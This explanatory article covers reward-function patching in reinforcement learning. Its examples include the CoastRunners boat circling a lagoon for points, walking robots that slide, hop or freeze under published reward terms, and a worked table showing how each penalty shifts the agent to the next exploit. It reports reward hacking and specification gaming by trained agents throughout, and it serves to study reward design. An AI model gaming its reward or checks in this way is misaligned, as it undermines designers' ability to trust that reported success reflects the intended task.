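# Reward-function patching: why a penalty that blocks one exploit often produces another

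## What is reward-function patching, and why do designers do it?

Reward-function patching is a way to correct the behaviour of a machine that learns by trial and error. The machine earns points for what it does, and training makes it better at earning them. When it finds a way to earn points that its designers did not want, they change the scoring rule, usually by adding a penalty for the unwanted behaviour, and train it again. This sometimes produces the behaviour they wanted, but sometimes the machine learns a different unwanted behaviour and they add another penalty.

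### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reward functions are part of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that controls something, such as a robot or a game character) improves at a task through repeated attempts. At each time step the agent is in some state, such as the joint angles of a robot arm and the positions of the objects on the table. It takes an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the reward function gives the agent a number, called the reward. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. In *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of accounts of surprising machine behaviour, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot that gets positive rewards for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative rewards for breaking it.

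Training does not aim at the reward of any single step. It aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over an episode (one attempt from start to finish), usually with later rewards counting for less:

G = r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + γ³ r_3 + …

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after a hundred steps adds about 0.37 to the return; with γ = 0.9 it adds about 0.00003. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected return. Training is a search for such a policy. The agent starts with more or less random behaviour, and the learning algorithm shifts the policy towards actions that led to higher returns. Only the rewards guide this search, so anything the designer wanted but left out of the reward function has no effect on it.

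### Why the reward is a stand-in

In the standard reinforcement learning textbook, Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto write that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A designer who followed this advice strictly would often give a reward of 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Practitioners rarely use sparse rewards like this because they can be so hard to learn from, according to *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023).

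A puzzle from *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) shows the difficulty. An agent must turn a random row of n bits into a random target row by flipping one bit at a time, and the reward is −1 at every step until the rows match. A standard algorithm of the time could solve the puzzle with 13 bits (8,192 possible rows) but failed with more. Above 40 bits there are more than a trillion possible rows, and standard algorithms will in practice never receive any reward except −1. If every attempt earns the same reward, there is no basis for choosing one policy over another. The usual remedy is a dense reward, which changes as the agent makes progress. Here it could be minus the number of bits that are still wrong, so that every correct flip immediately raises the reward. Adding reward for intermediate progress is called reward shaping.

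In the puzzle, the dense reward fits the task because only the target row has no wrong bits. Few real tasks have such a convenient measure of progress. In NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, the goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect success, but Dharna and colleagues explain that it happens too rarely for an agent to learn anything from it. Researchers therefore commonly train on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends a level. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters.

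Other tasks have no clean test of success. A self-driving car has to balance safety, efficiency, comfort and the law, and *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) points out that it is not obvious how to write down the right balance. The designer looks at some representative traffic scenes and writes a reward that gives good driving in those. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that people generally write rewards this way, with particular training scenarios in mind, and that the same reward can mislead an agent that meets, say, a new type of terrain. The paper therefore suggests treating a written reward as evidence about what the designer wants rather than as the definition of it.

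When the intended task is too rare to learn from or too hard to write down, designers train on a proxy reward, a reward function that stands in for it. The proxy may closely match the task for the behaviours the designer thought of, but training searches a much larger set. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a designer who notices that a cleaning robot's success correlates with how much bleach it uses, and rewards it for using bleach. The robot might then pour the bleach down the drain. Goodhart's law, in its common wording, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". An exploit is a behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward and badly on the intended task. Researchers call learning an exploit "reward hacking" or "specification gaming", the term that Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) prefer in *Specification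 gaming*.

Designers can rarely avoid the problem by returning to the sparse reward. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, describes a trade-off between rewards that are easy to optimise but may be poorly aligned with the designer's intent, and rewards that are well aligned but hard to learn from.

### The boat that did not finish the race

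The best-known exploit comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. In the computer game CoastRunners, boats race around a course, and players understand the aim to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race, and included the game in an internal benchmark for testing learning systems on racing games.

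The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and drove the wrong way along the track. Its score averaged 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The training had worked correctly. Suppose, with invented numbers and no discounting, that a normal race yields 1,000 points and each circle of the lagoon yields 60. After 17 circles the boat has more points than a normal race would yield, and every further circle adds 60 more. Krakovna and colleagues classify the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy.

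Nine years later, Clark (2025) returned to the boat in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, a speech he gave when he was at Anthropic. He saw no difference between it and a language model that optimises some confusing reward for being helpful. That is an analogy, but there are also recent measurements, at least for simulated robots. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* presents two simple movement scripts for a simulated humanoid, one that hops while facing backwards and one that rocks in place. Both scored at least 75 percent on rewards that a public benchmark uses for walking and crawling.

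The obvious patches to the boat's reward are penalties for catching fire, for each collision, and for driving against the direction of the race. A designer could also add a small penalty for every second on the water, to discourage lingering, and a large bonus for crossing the finish line, to make racing worth more. OpenAI proposed none of these in its 2016 post. Besides more care in designing rewards, it suggested learning from human demonstrations, using human feedback on the agent's play, and inferring a reward from many similar games.

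The designer can't easily tell in advance whether the penalties would have worked. In the invented numbers above, a 20-point penalty for a fire lowers the value of a circle to 40, and circling in the lagoon still becomes the better strategy, after 26 circles instead of 17. A 60-point penalty cancels the whole gain from a circle with a fire. But a circle without a fire would still be worth 60 points, and the designer would have to retrain the boat to find out whether it can circle without catching fire.

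### The patching cycle

A patch is a reward term, usually a penalty or a bonus, that a designer adds after seeing an exploit in order to remove it. Patching then runs as a cycle of four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward function.
2. Observe what the policy does, and notice an exploit.
3. Add a term to the reward function that makes the exploit less profitable.
4. Retrain on the new reward function, and go back to observing.

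Reward design in general follows much the same loop, jokingly called "graduate student descent" after the optimisation method gradient descent. Designers work this way because they can see the exploit, the penalty may take only a line of code, and the rest of the reward stays the same. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thought that iterative development could often correct such problems without much harm in the relatively simple systems of the day. Trial and error is also the normal practice, as nearly all the experts in a small survey by Booth and colleagues confirmed.

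After k patches the reward function is

R_k = R_0 − w_1 P_1 − … − w_k P_k

R_0 is the original proxy reward. Each P_i measures how much of the i-th unwanted behaviour occurs at a given step (for the boat, 1 if it is on fire and 0 if not), and the penalty weight w_i sets how much that counts relative to the other terms. A bonus is a penalty with the sign reversed. Since the return is a sum, a policy's return under R_k is its return under R_0 minus, for each penalty, w_i times the discounted total of P_i over the episode. A policy that never triggers a penalty therefore keeps the same return it had before the first patch.

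The formula simplifies practice, because designers also change weights they set earlier. In much recent work, language models write the reward code and revise it after each round of training. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the later rounds seem mainly to adjust the coefficients of a weighted sum.

The terms of a long reward function look alike on the page, but designers put them there for three different purposes.

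Krakovna and colleagues describe a Lego task in which a robot arm had to put a red block on top of a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the agent collected it by flipping the red block over. A fuller description of a stacked block would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face, and its bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block.

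Designers add shaping terms to a reward function to speed up learning. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) notes that countless reward functions can yield the same optimal behaviour, and the choice among them affects how fast an agent learns it. Shaping terms can also change which policy is optimal, unless they take a special form called potential-based shaping.

*Forbidding an exploit.* The terms −w_i P_i penalise exploits. Designers can also penalise a harm they foresee, such as a robot knocking over a vase. Amodei and colleagues add that a room may hold many other things a robot could disrupt, such as electrical sockets and walls, and that it may not be feasible to find and penalise every possible disruption.

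In training, all of these terms add up to one number, so a designer who raises a weight to speed up learning may also unintentionally change the task that the reward function defines.

A designer can also leave the reward function alone and change the environment. Dharna and colleagues think that the CoastRunners agent would probably not have learned to circle forever if the targets had been in slightly different places or the course had no lagoon. Someone with access to the game's code could also make each target stay down after the first hit. A penalty would only reduce the net reward for circling, whereas this change would remove the reward for hitting the same targets again. Krakovna and colleagues count both the reward and the training environment as parts of the task specification, but only the penalty is a patch in the sense used here. Changing the environment is an option only for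 designers who control the world the agent will act in, which makers of self-driving cars, for example, do not.

### Does the sequence arrive anywhere?

The cycle produces a sequence of reward functions R_0, R_1, R_2, ..., and the central question about patching is whether that sequence reaches a reward function whose best policy does the intended task. In He and Dragan's account, a designer writes a reward that works in the environments tested so far, meets a new environment where it fails, adds that environment to the set, and revises the reward. They write that lucky designers have a suitable reward by the time they deploy the system, but that for many systems the process never ends.

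The question concerns the best policy under the reward, which is a stricter test than designers can usually apply, because they see only the policy their algorithm found. Researchers often define a well-designed reward function as one where the policy trained on it does well on a separate measure of what the designer cares about. A reward function can pass that test and still contain an exploit. Krakovna and colleagues warn that even when a reward is only slightly wrong, a very good algorithm may find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would have missed it and stayed closer to what the designer wanted. So when the unwanted behaviour stops after the third patch, the reward function may be right, or the search may have been too weak to find what is still wrong with it.

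## What does a patched reward function look like for a walking robot?

Walking robots are a good example for studying a patched reward line by line, because researchers often publish the whole reward function as a table, with a formula and a weight for every term. People can also see at a glance that a gait is wrong, but would struggle to specify a correct one.

### Rewarding forward speed

The simplest reward for walking is forward speed. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, Irpan (2018) describes a training run that rewarded the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that can only move forwards or backwards in a vertical plane, for its velocity. It was supposed to learn to run, but it learned to move forward while lying on its back.

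Irpan offers a guess at how this happened. Early in training, when the robot moved at random, falling forward earned more reward than standing still, so the policy learned to fall forward. It then learned to turn the fall into a backflip with one strong push, which earned slightly more. Once the robot was flipping every time, shuffling along on its back was probably easier to learn than getting up and running.

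He calls this a local optimum rather than reward hacking, meaning a policy that small changes cannot improve although a very different policy would earn more. He thinks such cases are much more common than reward hacking. In the boat race, the reward function was wrong because staying in the lagoon earned more than finishing. The half-cheetah would have earned more by running, but the search had not found how. A penalty for lying upside down might still help by making the early falls less attractive, but the designer would be changing the reward function to make up for a weak search.

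It is often hard to tell which of the two problems a designer has. Heess, TB and colleagues (2017), in *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, trained three simulated bodies at DeepMind on courses with hurdles, gaps and walls, and deliberately kept the rewards simple. The reward for the humanoid was

r = min(v_x, v_max) − 0.005(v_x² + v_y²) − 0.05y² − 0.02‖u‖² + 0.02

Here v_x is forward speed, v_y is sideways speed, v_max is a cap on the speed that counts (usually 4 metres per second), y is the distance from the centre of the track and u is the control signal to the joints. The last 0.02 is a small reward for not having fallen. The humanoid learned to cross the obstacles, but many runs ended in what the paper calls "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory gaits". Runs with identical settings produced quite different gaits. Some runs with odd gaits learned more slowly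 or ended with a lower reward, which suggests a local optimum. Others did as well as the runs with normal-looking gaits, and in those cases the reward function does not favour the gait that people like.

Even this "simple" approach included terms about posture. The reward for the planar walker, another two-legged body, was

r = 10v_x + 0.5n_z − |h − 1.2| − 10·[h < 0.3] − 0.1‖u‖²

The number n_z is 1 when the torso is upright and −1 when it is upside down, h is the height of the torso above the feet in metres, and the bracket is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Turning upside down therefore lowers the reward by 1 point, which the walker could offset by moving 0.1 metres per second faster. The height terms are much stronger, and a torso less than 0.3 metres above the feet lowers the reward by almost 11 points, equivalent to more than 1 metre per second of speed. Heess and colleagues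 took such terms from earlier reward functions and did not tune them carefully.

### What the fall cutoff hides

Heess and colleagues also ended an episode when the humanoid fell. In some runs this happened when its head came within 0.9 metres of its feet, in others when its head was less than 1.1 metres above the ground. This cutoff has a similar effect to a reward term, because a robot that has fallen earns no more reward. Dharna and colleagues explain that ending episodes early saves computing time and makes learning more stable. Without the cutoff, a robot might walk well for ten seconds and then thrash on the ground for the rest of the episode, and the penalties for thrashing would count against the earlier good steps.

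In work published in 2024, Batra and colleagues removed the cutoff. Their algorithm searched for as many different gaits as possible, rather than one best gait, and sorted them by how much of the time each foot was on the ground. The researchers had assumed that no gait could keep both feet off the ground nearly all the time. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, so that its feet hardly touched the ground. In an earlier experiment with a similar search, a six-legged robot flipped onto its back and moved quickly without using its feet.

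Both searches show that gliding on the hips was physically possible and that the cutoff had kept this gait from appearing. A designer who has only trained with a cutoff does not know what the reward function would produce without one. However, both searches targeted unusual gaits, so they are not evidence that an agent trained only for speed would glide on its hips.

*Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022) describes a legged robot trained in simulation to reach a target location. Its policy learned to jump or lean towards the target just before time ran out. The simulated episode ended before the robot hit the ground, but a real robot has no such cutoff and would have crashed.

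Cutoffs can also create a new exploit. Irpan heard from a coworker about an agent that had to navigate a room, in episodes that ended if it walked out of bounds. Negative rewards were common and positive ones were hard to get, so the agent learned to leave the room as quickly as possible. A walking robot could do the equivalent by falling over on purpose. Many reward functions include a penalty for ending the episode, such as 10 points for a four-legged robot in *MPC-Injection* (2026) and 200 for a humanoid in *Bridging the Gap* (2026). The size of the penalty needed depends on the other terms. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that loses 0.1 points at every step has a return of −10 if it never falls, so a 10-point penalty for falling would only just cancel the advantage of falling at once.

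### A four-legged and a two-legged robot compared

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog, by simulating thousands of copies at once. Their reward function is a weighted sum of nine terms. It does not reward speed as such. An operator gives the robot a target velocity, and the main term measures how closely the robot matches it:

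φ(v_cmd − v) = exp(−‖v_cmd − v‖² / 0.25)

The result is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the error grows. An error of 0.5 metres per second gives 0.37, and an error of 1 metre per second gives 0.02. A robot gains nothing by going faster than the commanded speed.

The table compares this reward with the one for humanoid walking in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which has 17 terms and a separate safety reward. It includes only the humanoid terms that have a counterpart in the quadruped's reward, plus those for body level and height.

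| Term | Quadruped, 2021: formula (weight) | Humanoid, 2026: formula (weight) | Effect of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | φ(v_cmd − v) (1) | G(v_x − v_cmd) (1 → 3) | Encourages walking at the requested speed |
| Direction | φ(ω_cmd − ω_z) (0.5) | G(e_y)·G(e_ψ) (1.5 → 3) | Encourages the requested turn, or a straight line |
| Body level | none | G(‖g_xy‖) (1.8) | Blocks leaning and lying down |
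| Rocking | −‖ω_xy‖² (0.05) | −(ω_x² + ω_y²) (1) | Blocks pitching and rolling |
| Base height | none | G(z − 0.793) (1) | Blocks crouching and overstretched legs |
| Vertical velocity | −v_z² (4) | −(v_y² + v_z²) (0.5) | Blocks bouncing and hopping |
| Foot air time | Σ(t_air − 0.5) (2) | none; separate terms for foot timing (1) and stride length (1) | Encourages long steps, blocks shuffling |
| Joint torque | −‖τ‖² (0.00002) | none; penalises large actions, −‖a‖² (0.1) | Blocks straining |
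| Joint motion | −‖q̈‖² − ‖q̇‖² (0.001) | none | Blocks fast, jerky joints |
| Action rate | −‖q̇_target‖² (0.25) | −‖a_t − a_(t−1)‖² (0.15) | Blocks trembling |
| Knee and shank contact | −n_collision (0.001) | none | Blocks crawling and bumping into steps |

In these formulas, v is velocity and ω is turning rate, with x pointing forward, y sideways and z up. The error e_y is the distance from a straight line, and e_ψ is the error in heading. g_xy is the part of gravity that the robot senses along x and y, which is zero when the body is level. Judging by its notation, G is a bell-shaped score like φ. An arrow marks a weight that changes from the first value to the second. The quadruped's weights omit a shared factor, the length of a time step.

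The quadruped's reward has no term for keeping the body level or at a certain height. It only penalises rocking and vertical movement, and a robot could in principle do well on both while crouching. Rudin and colleagues saw something similar. Their policies always settled on a trot, but often with a dragging leg or a body that was unreasonably high or low. They removed these faults by adjusting the existing reward weights. Other designers use a height term. *MPC-Injection* rewards a four-legged robot for keeping its body near 0.27 metres. *S2M-Trek* (2026), which trains a wheel-legged robot to carry balls on a plate, penalises both height errors and tilt.

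The humanoid's designers specify much more of the gait than Rudin and colleagues, who left the choice of gait to training. Six of the humanoid's reward terms cover the timing of the feet, stride length, the symmetry of the legs, how high the feet lift, whether they slip and how softly they land.

The humanoid reward in the table has no torque or contact penalty, but others do. *Towards Miniature Humanoid Tele-Loco-Manipulation Using Virtual Reality and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) penalises torque with a weight of 0.002 and subtracts 10 points when the arms, body or head make contact. In *Learning Versatile Humanoid Manipulation with Touch Dreaming* (2026), the penalty for undesired contacts has a weight of 1, the same as the reward for matching the commanded speed.

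The effect of a penalty depends on both its weight and the size of the quantity that the weight multiplies. The quadruped's torque weight is only 0.00002, but if each of its 12 joints applies 40 newton metres, the squared torques add up to 19,200 and the penalty is 0.38 points, more than a third of the highest possible reward for speed. The contact weight is 0.001, so the penalty for a knee on the ground is a thousandth of the reward for perfect speed tracking over the same time. Unless the published figure is a misprint, this term can hardly have influenced the robot's behaviour. Contact between the ground and the robot's body ended the episode, which was probably a much stronger deterrent.

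### Which terms respond to something the designers saw?

Readers can't tell from a reward table which terms are patches. Rudin and colleagues give a general reason in the text for most of their terms. The penalties on torque, acceleration, changes in joint targets and collisions make the motion smoother and more natural, and the air-time term produces longer steps, which look better. They link only one term, which is not in the table, to a specific failure. When they applied the method to Cassie, a two-legged robot, it did not learn to walk until they added a reward for standing on one foot.

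van Marum, Shrestha and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reward Design and Evaluation for Robust Humanoid Standing and Walking*, give a fuller history. They wanted a reward for the humanoid Digit that constrained its movements as little as possible. They listed the terms that earlier studies of legged robots had used, and then added terms one after another as they watched what intermediate policies did. With only the terms for following commands, the robot hopped along on both feet. This satisfied the commands but was not walking.

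They found five changes that could each turn the hopping into walking:

- a reward for keeping the body at a certain height
- rewards and inputs tied to a clock
- a different amount of random exploration in training
- a reward for changes in which foot touches the ground
- a reward for having exactly one foot on the ground

They chose the last one because it was the most reliable and needed no tuning. The robot earns 1 point at each step if only one foot was on the ground at some moment in the past 0.2 seconds. The grace period lets both feet touch the ground briefly as the robot shifts its weight from one to the other.

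When the command was to stand, van Marum and colleagues gave the full point for any foot position and relied on the other reward terms to favour standing still. They decided against rewarding the robot for having both feet on the ground because that would penalise the step it has to take to recover from a push. It would also encourage a robot that is stopping to put its feet down in the nearest position instead of the most stable one.

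They also added terms for style, including body height and foot air time, and say they don't know why these are necessary. The other terms may not fully describe good walking, or the learning algorithm may not optimize them well. The same doubt arose with Irpan's half-cheetah.

Designers sometimes close a loophole before an agent uses it. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) penalises the absolute value of the mechanical work the joints do. Work is negative when a joint is pushed against the direction of its motor, so without the absolute value, the penalty would become a reward. Using the absolute value prevents a policy from earning that reward through errors in the simulation of contacts.

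Designers copy reward terms from each other, so a term in a new reward function may be a patch for a behavior that another group saw on a different robot. Someone who wants to remove the term may have no way to find out what it was for.

### Side effects

Every penalty on movement makes standing still more attractive. Suppose the operator tells Rudin and colleagues' quadruped to walk straight ahead at 0.5 metres per second. If it stands still, it earns 0.37 for speed and the full 0.5 for not turning, for a total of 0.87 out of a possible 1.5 points. Leaving aside the air-time bonus, walking can add at most 0.63. If the extra penalties for walking exceed that, the best policy is to stand still. This is a calculation from the published formulas, and Rudin and colleagues do not report a robot that froze.

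A robot given a speed command has to compromise between matching that speed and keeping its penalties low. To avoid this, *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* rewards the robot for being at the target at the end of the episode and does not prescribe how it gets there. The policy learned to wait until the last moment and then run, because of discounting. The reward for arriving comes at the end whatever the robot does before, but the penalties for walking count for less if they come later. With a discount factor of 0.99 and 50 steps a second, delaying a penalty by one second reduces its effect by about 40 percent. The designers responded by adding a penalty for stalling. *Agile But Safe* (2024), which trains robots to run fast without collisions, also penalises waiting.

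*S2M-Trek* seems designed to avoid the same danger. It penalises the movement of the balls on the robot's plate, but it penalises horizontal movement less than vertical movement, so that the robot does not have to freeze to keep the balls still.

The penalty on vertical velocity can make a robot earn more reward by climbing stairs more slowly than the operator asked. Rudin and colleagues tested their robot on steps 0.3 metres deep and up to 0.2 metres high, with a command to move forward at 0.75 metres per second. On the highest steps, a robot that followed the command would rise at 0.5 metres per second and lose 4 × 0.5² = 1 point, as much as the most it can earn for speed. The speed reward minus this penalty is highest at a forward speed of a little under 0.5 metres per second. Nearly all the robots still managed the stairs in simulation, but the test did not measure how well they kept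 to the commanded speed.

Rewarding a robot for the time its feet spend in the air could encourage it to stamp on the spot. In van Marum and colleagues' version, the robot loses 0.4 points each time a foot lands and gains a point for every second the foot was in the air. A 0.3-second step therefore loses 0.1 points and a 0.6-second step gains 0.2, so the term discourages rapid stamping but would reward slow marching on the spot. Some newer formulas remove that reward. *ULC* (2025), a controller for humanoids, counts air time only when exactly one foot is on the ground and the commanded speed is above 0.1 metres per second. *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion for a Heavy Hydraulic Robot Using an Actuator Model* (2026) switches, when the command is zero, to a formula that favours keeping the feet down. None of these papers describes a robot that marched on the spot for the bonus, so the conditions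 may be precautions.

Designers disagree about whether this term should reward or penalise long steps. The quadruped's reward function gives a bonus for steps longer than 0.5 seconds, while *SSR* (2026), which trains humanoids to cross difficult terrain, penalises steps longer than 0.4 seconds.

Reward terms for posture can penalise a robot when it needs an unusual posture. Van Marum and colleagues warn that rewards which prescribe a gait in detail may be counterproductive, because a robot may need to move very differently to stay upright after a push. A fixed target height would also penalise a robot for ducking under a table. *ULC* avoids this by making pelvis height part of the command.

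Penalizing every knee contact would cause a similar problem for robots that use their knees to climb. In *Light-Loco-Parkour*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to vault over boxes and climb onto platforms, using its hands and knees for support. They write that policies trained on reward alone tend to rely on the legs, and that getting a robot to coordinate its arms, torso and knees takes extensive reward shaping. They used recorded movements as a guide for these skills. They do not blame contact penalties for these difficulties.

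The penalties on torque and action rate probably slow the robot's reaction to a push, because a quick correction needs high torque and a sudden change of action. This is an inference from the formulas. Rudin and colleagues do report that they had to lower the torque penalty for the Unitree A1, which weighs about a quarter as much as ANYmal.

### From simulation to real robots

Rewards of this kind have produced robots that walk. Rudin and colleagues trained their policy in under 20 minutes and ran it on a real ANYmal without extra filtering of its actions. The robot went up and down stairs and handled obstacles. They limited the commanded speed to 0.6 metres per second because the robot's imperfect terrain map caused problems at higher speeds. Van Marum and colleagues' Digit could stand, walk and switch between the two, and it withstood half-second pushes of 150 newtons from the side and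 200 newtons along the direction it was facing. Chen and colleagues' 90-centimetre humanoid walked over natural terrain outdoors and crossed stepping stones and a narrow plank. They trained its basic walking policy using reward alone.

Many of the reward terms are also still in use. *Bridging the Gap* trains three models of four-legged robot, including the A1, with the same kinds of penalty on vertical velocity, rocking and torque that Rudin and colleagues used five years earlier. The weight on rocking is still 0.05, but the other two weights have changed.

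The papers give much less detail about how many attempts this took. Rudin and colleagues write only that they obtained a policy fit for the real robot after tuning the reward weights. They present faster iteration as one of the main benefits of their method, and at 20 minutes per training run, a designer could try 24 versions in an eight-hour day. The weights they settled on also worked unchanged for an older ANYmal and for one with an arm on its back. Van Marum and colleagues describe the order in which they added terms but not how many versions they discarded. The published tables list only the rewards that worked in the end, so a designer cannot learn from them how often this approach fails.

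Van Marum and colleagues also found that informal testing could mislead them. Early on, they concluded that training with a wider variety of pushes did not help. They changed their minds after building a device that pulled the real robot with a measured force for a set time.

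## Why does blocking one exploit lead to another?

A penalty lowers the return of the behaviours that trigger it and leaves the ranking of all the others unchanged. If the penalty is large enough, training moves to the highest-return behaviour that does not trigger it. The designer usually doesn't know in advance which behaviour that is, because the last round of training showed only the one that ranked highest before the penalty was added.

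Published reward tables leave these steps out, so an invented robot is easier to follow.

### Five gaits and three penalties

Suppose a simulated two-legged robot can move in only five ways, and its reward is its forward speed. The designer wants it to walk. The table shows each gait's return as the designer adds penalties one at a time, with the highest return in each column in bold. The last three columns use three different weights, w, for the final penalty.

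| Gait | Speed only | Inverted torso, −2 | Knee contact, −2 | Bobbing, w = 0.5 | Bobbing, w = 2 | Bobbing, w = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-slide | **3.0** | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | **1.0** |
| Knee-shuffle | 2.8 | **2.8** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Hop | 2.6 | 2.6 | **2.6** | **2.1** | 0.6 | −1.4 |
| Walk | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.85 | **1.4** | 0.8 |
| Stand | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot first learns to slide on its back. A penalty of 2 for an inverted torso stops the sliding, so the robot switches to shuffling on its knees, which already had the second-highest score. A penalty of 2 for knee contact stops the shuffling, and the robot hops instead. Neither penalty changes the score for walking, which is still 2.0. Walking has risen from fourth place to second only because sliding and shuffling now score lower.

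Hopping differs from walking only in degree. A hopping robot bobs up and down a lot (1.0 on some scale), but a walking robot bobs too (0.3), so a penalty on bobbing lowers both scores:

hop = 2.6 − 1.0w

walk = 2.0 − 0.3w

Walking scores higher than hopping when 0.7w is more than 0.6, so the weight w must be above about 0.86. Sliding on its back involves no bobbing, so the robot's score for that stays at 1.0. Walking scores higher than sliding only when 2.0 − 0.3w is more than 1.0, so w must also be below about 3.33. If the designer sets w to 4, the robot goes back to sliding on its back, even though the penalty for that is still in place.

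The designer could have avoided this upper limit with a different penalty. Hopping lifts both feet at once, unlike walking, so a penalty for having both feet in the air would lower the hop's score and leave walking at 2.0. Van Marum and colleagues responded similarly when their humanoid hopped, by rewarding it for having exactly one foot on the ground.

In this example, patching succeeds only when every gait that scored above walking has dropped below it, and no gait lowered by an earlier patch has risen back above it. The designer can check this on paper for five gaits, but a real robot has far too many to list. A patch can miss a close variant of the old exploit, reward a new unwanted behaviour, or let an earlier exploit return. A wider search can also find gaits that the designer has never seen.

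### Behaviours just outside the penalty

The knee-shuffle is not especially similar to the back-slide, but if the robot had thousands of gaits to choose from, the next best would often be very similar to the one the designer had just penalised. As Stuart Armstrong explains in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the agent was doing the banned behaviour because it scored well, so similar behaviours probably score well too. If the penalty for an inverted torso applies only beyond a tilt of 90 degrees, a robot that slides on its side at 89 degrees escapes it and may be almost as fast.

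Armstrong's example is a cleaning robot that knocks over a white vase. Its designers forbid it to break white vases, and it breaks a blue one. They then forbid it to break blue vases, and go on to forbid breaking red and mauve-turquoise ones.

The obvious answer is to write a wider penalty, but that has a cost as well. Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Alignment Flywheel-Guided Suppression Patching for Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider reward functions that a neural network has learned from demonstrations. Such a network might, for example, learn from recordings of walking to reward an unusual stationary pose. They argue that correcting only the observed state would be too narrow, while a global change could affect behaviour the designer wants to keep. Their patch therefore lowers the reward most at the faulty state and less at states further away, in proportion to

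exp(−d² / 2σ²)

Here d is the distance from the faulty state, measured in the network's internal coordinates, and σ sets the width of the patch. The patch has 61 percent of its full effect at a distance of σ, 14 percent at 2σ and 1 percent at 3σ. A small σ leaves nearby states with their high reward, while a large one starts to lower the reward for good behaviour. Malomgré and Simoens therefore test each patch on states from the demonstrations, and reject or narrow it if it lowers their reward. After finding a flaw, they also search the states around it more closely.

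Changing the rules of a human contest can also create new loopholes. A comment under Armstrong's post quotes Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko helped him design fleets for a naval war game. The rules required part of each fleet to stay behind the battle line as fuel tenders. Eurisko's heuristics led Lenat to use warships as tenders, which then swapped places with damaged ships from the front. The organisers made the swap slower from 1982. According to Lenat, the new rules created more loopholes than they closed. One was to have a damaged ship sink itself so that it would not reduce the fleet's agility. Both tricks get a damaged ship out of the way. This is only an analogy for reward patching, because the organisers changed the rules of the game and Lenat helped design the fleets.

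### Behaviours that the patch rewards

A patch can also create a new exploit by rewarding behavior that earned nothing before. The plainest case is a bonus that the agent can collect repeatedly. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden, who trained an agent to play Pokémon Red. To encourage exploration, he gave it a bonus whenever the screen looked different enough from all earlier screens. The agent left the first room but stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Whidden solved this by raising the threshold for what counted as new, so he did not need to add a penalty.

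A penalty can have a similar effect, because an agent can avoid many penalties by doing nothing. Suppose the designer in the worked example sees the back-slide reappear and doubles the penalties on an inverted torso and on knee contact. The back-slide now scores −1.0 and the knee-shuffle −1.2, so walking scores highest until the bobbing weight exceeds 6.67. Above that, standing still scores highest, because it scores 0 however many penalties the designer adds.

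*Artificial Intelligence for Prosthetics* (2019) describes how one team patched the reward in a competition to control a simulated human skeleton with a prosthetic leg. The original penalty for not moving was so small that agents stood still. The team multiplied the penalty by 8 and capped it at 12. Since moving at the right speed earned 10, standing still now scored slightly below zero. The team then added terms for bending the knees, facing the right way and not crossing the legs. When they tried positive rewards for these behaviours, the agent optimised towards what they call "fake rewards", so they used only penalties and capped the total at 9.

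Using only penalties leaves an agent no bonuses to farm, but makes it more likely to end the episode early, like the one in Irpan's story that walked out of the room. An agent may also stop moving because it might fall. Chen and colleagues write that a policy with no earlier training often stops before the hardest obstacles, such as balance beams and stepping stones. The common remedy is to add another term that rewards the robot for getting closer to a goal, but Chen and colleagues could not use it because their robot does not track its position.

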